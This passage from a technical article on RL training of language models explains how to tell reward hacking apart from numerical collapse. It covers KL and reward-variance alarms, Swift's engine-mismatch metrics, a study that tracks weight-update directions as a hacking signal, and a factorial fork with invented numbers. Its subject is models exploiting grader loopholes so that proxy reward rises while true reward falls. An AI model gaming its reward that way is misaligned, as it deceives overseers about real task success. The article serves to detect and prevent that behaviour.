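| Steadily growing KL with rising reward is a classic sign of over-optimisation | On the one-token task, where no exploit exists, one repaired run learned while its KL reached 8.5 |
| Set an alarm for when the standard deviation of reward within groups falls below 0.05 | With rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, the alarm sounds only when about one rollout in 70 still fails |

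The last row follows from arithmetic. A group of 16 rollouts with one failure has a standard deviation of 0.24, and a group with no failures has a standard deviation of zero, so the average across groups falls below 0.05 only when failures are very rare. By then an exploit would have been dominant for some time. Von Csefalvay qualifies some of these rules, noting for example that some growth in KL is healthy. The exploit experiments support his advice to read the model's outputs regularly more than they support his other advice.

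Framework documentation concentrates on engine mismatch. Swift can log the largest difference in log-perplexity, which is easy to mistake for the largest token mismatch. Log-perplexity is an average over all the tokens of an answer, so a single bad token like those in Meituan's run barely changes it. Swift's chi-squared metric has a similar problem because it averages $w^2-1$, where $w$ is the token weight from the earlier corrections. Meituan's bad tokens had a weight of about 0.025, so each one contributed about −1, which has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. The engineer has to find the largest gap from the saved token probabilities.

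Swift also offers four ways to correct the mismatch, by capping or discarding extreme weights for either single tokens or whole answers. The default threshold is 2. In *Beyond Precision*, capping token weights at 2 prevented the collapse, while discarding tokens with weights above 2 only delayed it slightly.

### Does the direction of the weight change help?

A detector that used only the weights would help when no trustworthy second grader exists. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a signal in the weights in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems whose prompts contained a loophole and compared a run that learned to exploit it with a clean run.

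For each weight matrix, they computed the total change since the start of training, $\Delta W_t=W_t-W_0$, and split it into simple patterns by singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W_t=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and pushes the output in one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers measured the similarity between the strongest output directions at steps 20 and 80, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

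The similarity averaged about 0.8 in the clean run for nearly all types of weight matrix, and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run. In the worst layers of the hacking run, it sometimes fell below 0.1. Using the five strongest directions instead of one showed the same pattern, with slightly lower values for both runs.

The researchers did not test the measure on an unstable run without an exploit, which is the comparison an engineer would need, or on a run that learned a legitimate skill late. Their result for exploits rests on two runs, and they call the study preliminary.

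The direction may have changed because most rollouts began to pass, rather than because of the exploit itself. The hacking run's reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps, between the two checkpoints. Groups that contain only passing rollouts stop contributing to the update, so once most groups are like this, the remaining groups and the KL penalty determine how the weights change. An honest run that mastered its problems equally fast might change direction in the same way.

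Theories of instability predict different results for this measure. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* attributes collapse to updates that keep pointing in one direction, which would make the similarity high, as in the clean run. *Beyond Precision* proposes that the updates become mostly noise, which should make it lower. For a pure random walk with equal-sized steps, the expected cosine between the total movement after 20 steps and after 80 is about $\sqrt{20/80}=0.5$. This figure describes the whole change, while the measured values describe its strongest direction, so they aren't directly comparable, but it shows that noise alone could produce a low reading.

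The researchers also used the idea as a remedy, keeping only the part of each later gradient that lay along the main output directions from a few steps of supervised training on clean data. Under ordinary training, the true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. With ten of these directions, it peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes. With one direction, the exploit did not take over within 400 steps.

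This is good evidence that the restriction delays the exploit in that setup. The restriction would be a poor diagnostic arm in a fork, because limiting the directions in which weights can move may also delay a numerical collapse. The study's loophole-free evaluation is a simpler way to diagnose the problem. It revealed the exploit without any analysis of the weights, with proxy reward near 0.9 and true reward falling to zero.

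### When an exploit and an instability occur together

The published experiments mostly study one fault at a time, but a real run can have both unstable training and reward hacking. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* lists reward hacking among the possible causes of a collapse, alongside poor settings and engine differences, and warns that the causes are hard to tell apart.

Numerical damage and an exploit can offset each other in the mean reward. If damage lowers the solved share from 0.40 to 0.20 while an exploit spreads to 0.20 of the rollouts, the mean reward is 0.40 before and after, and the curve looks like a plateau. Re-grading reveals the change immediately, but both faults reduce $s$, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from damage and how much comes from the model switching from honest solutions to the exploit.

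Testing the model on related tasks where the exploit is impossible can help, as HumanEval did for Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini.

An engine mismatch that makes honest solutions rarer could also speed up an exploit, although nobody seems to have tested this. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the exploit took over sooner when the models could get less reward by solving problems honestly. If a mismatch does have this effect, an exact engine would delay the exploit, and an engineer who looked only at the reward might blame the engine for the whole event and leave the loophole open.

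A fork that changes the two factors separately and together can reveal this. The numbers below are again invented, and each cell gives the mean reward followed by the solved share.

| | Loophole open | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary engine | 0.55 / 0.10 | 0.22 / 0.22 |
| Exact engine | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

With the loophole closed, the exact engine raises the solved share from 0.22 to 0.45. This effect doesn't show up in the reward when the loophole is open, because the two engines then earn almost the same amount. The loophole also lowers real success by 15 points, even with the exact engine.

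If a team can make only one repair at a time, it helps to close the loophole first. The mean reward then once again measures the share of problems solved, so the team can use the ordinary reward curve to judge the remaining arms.
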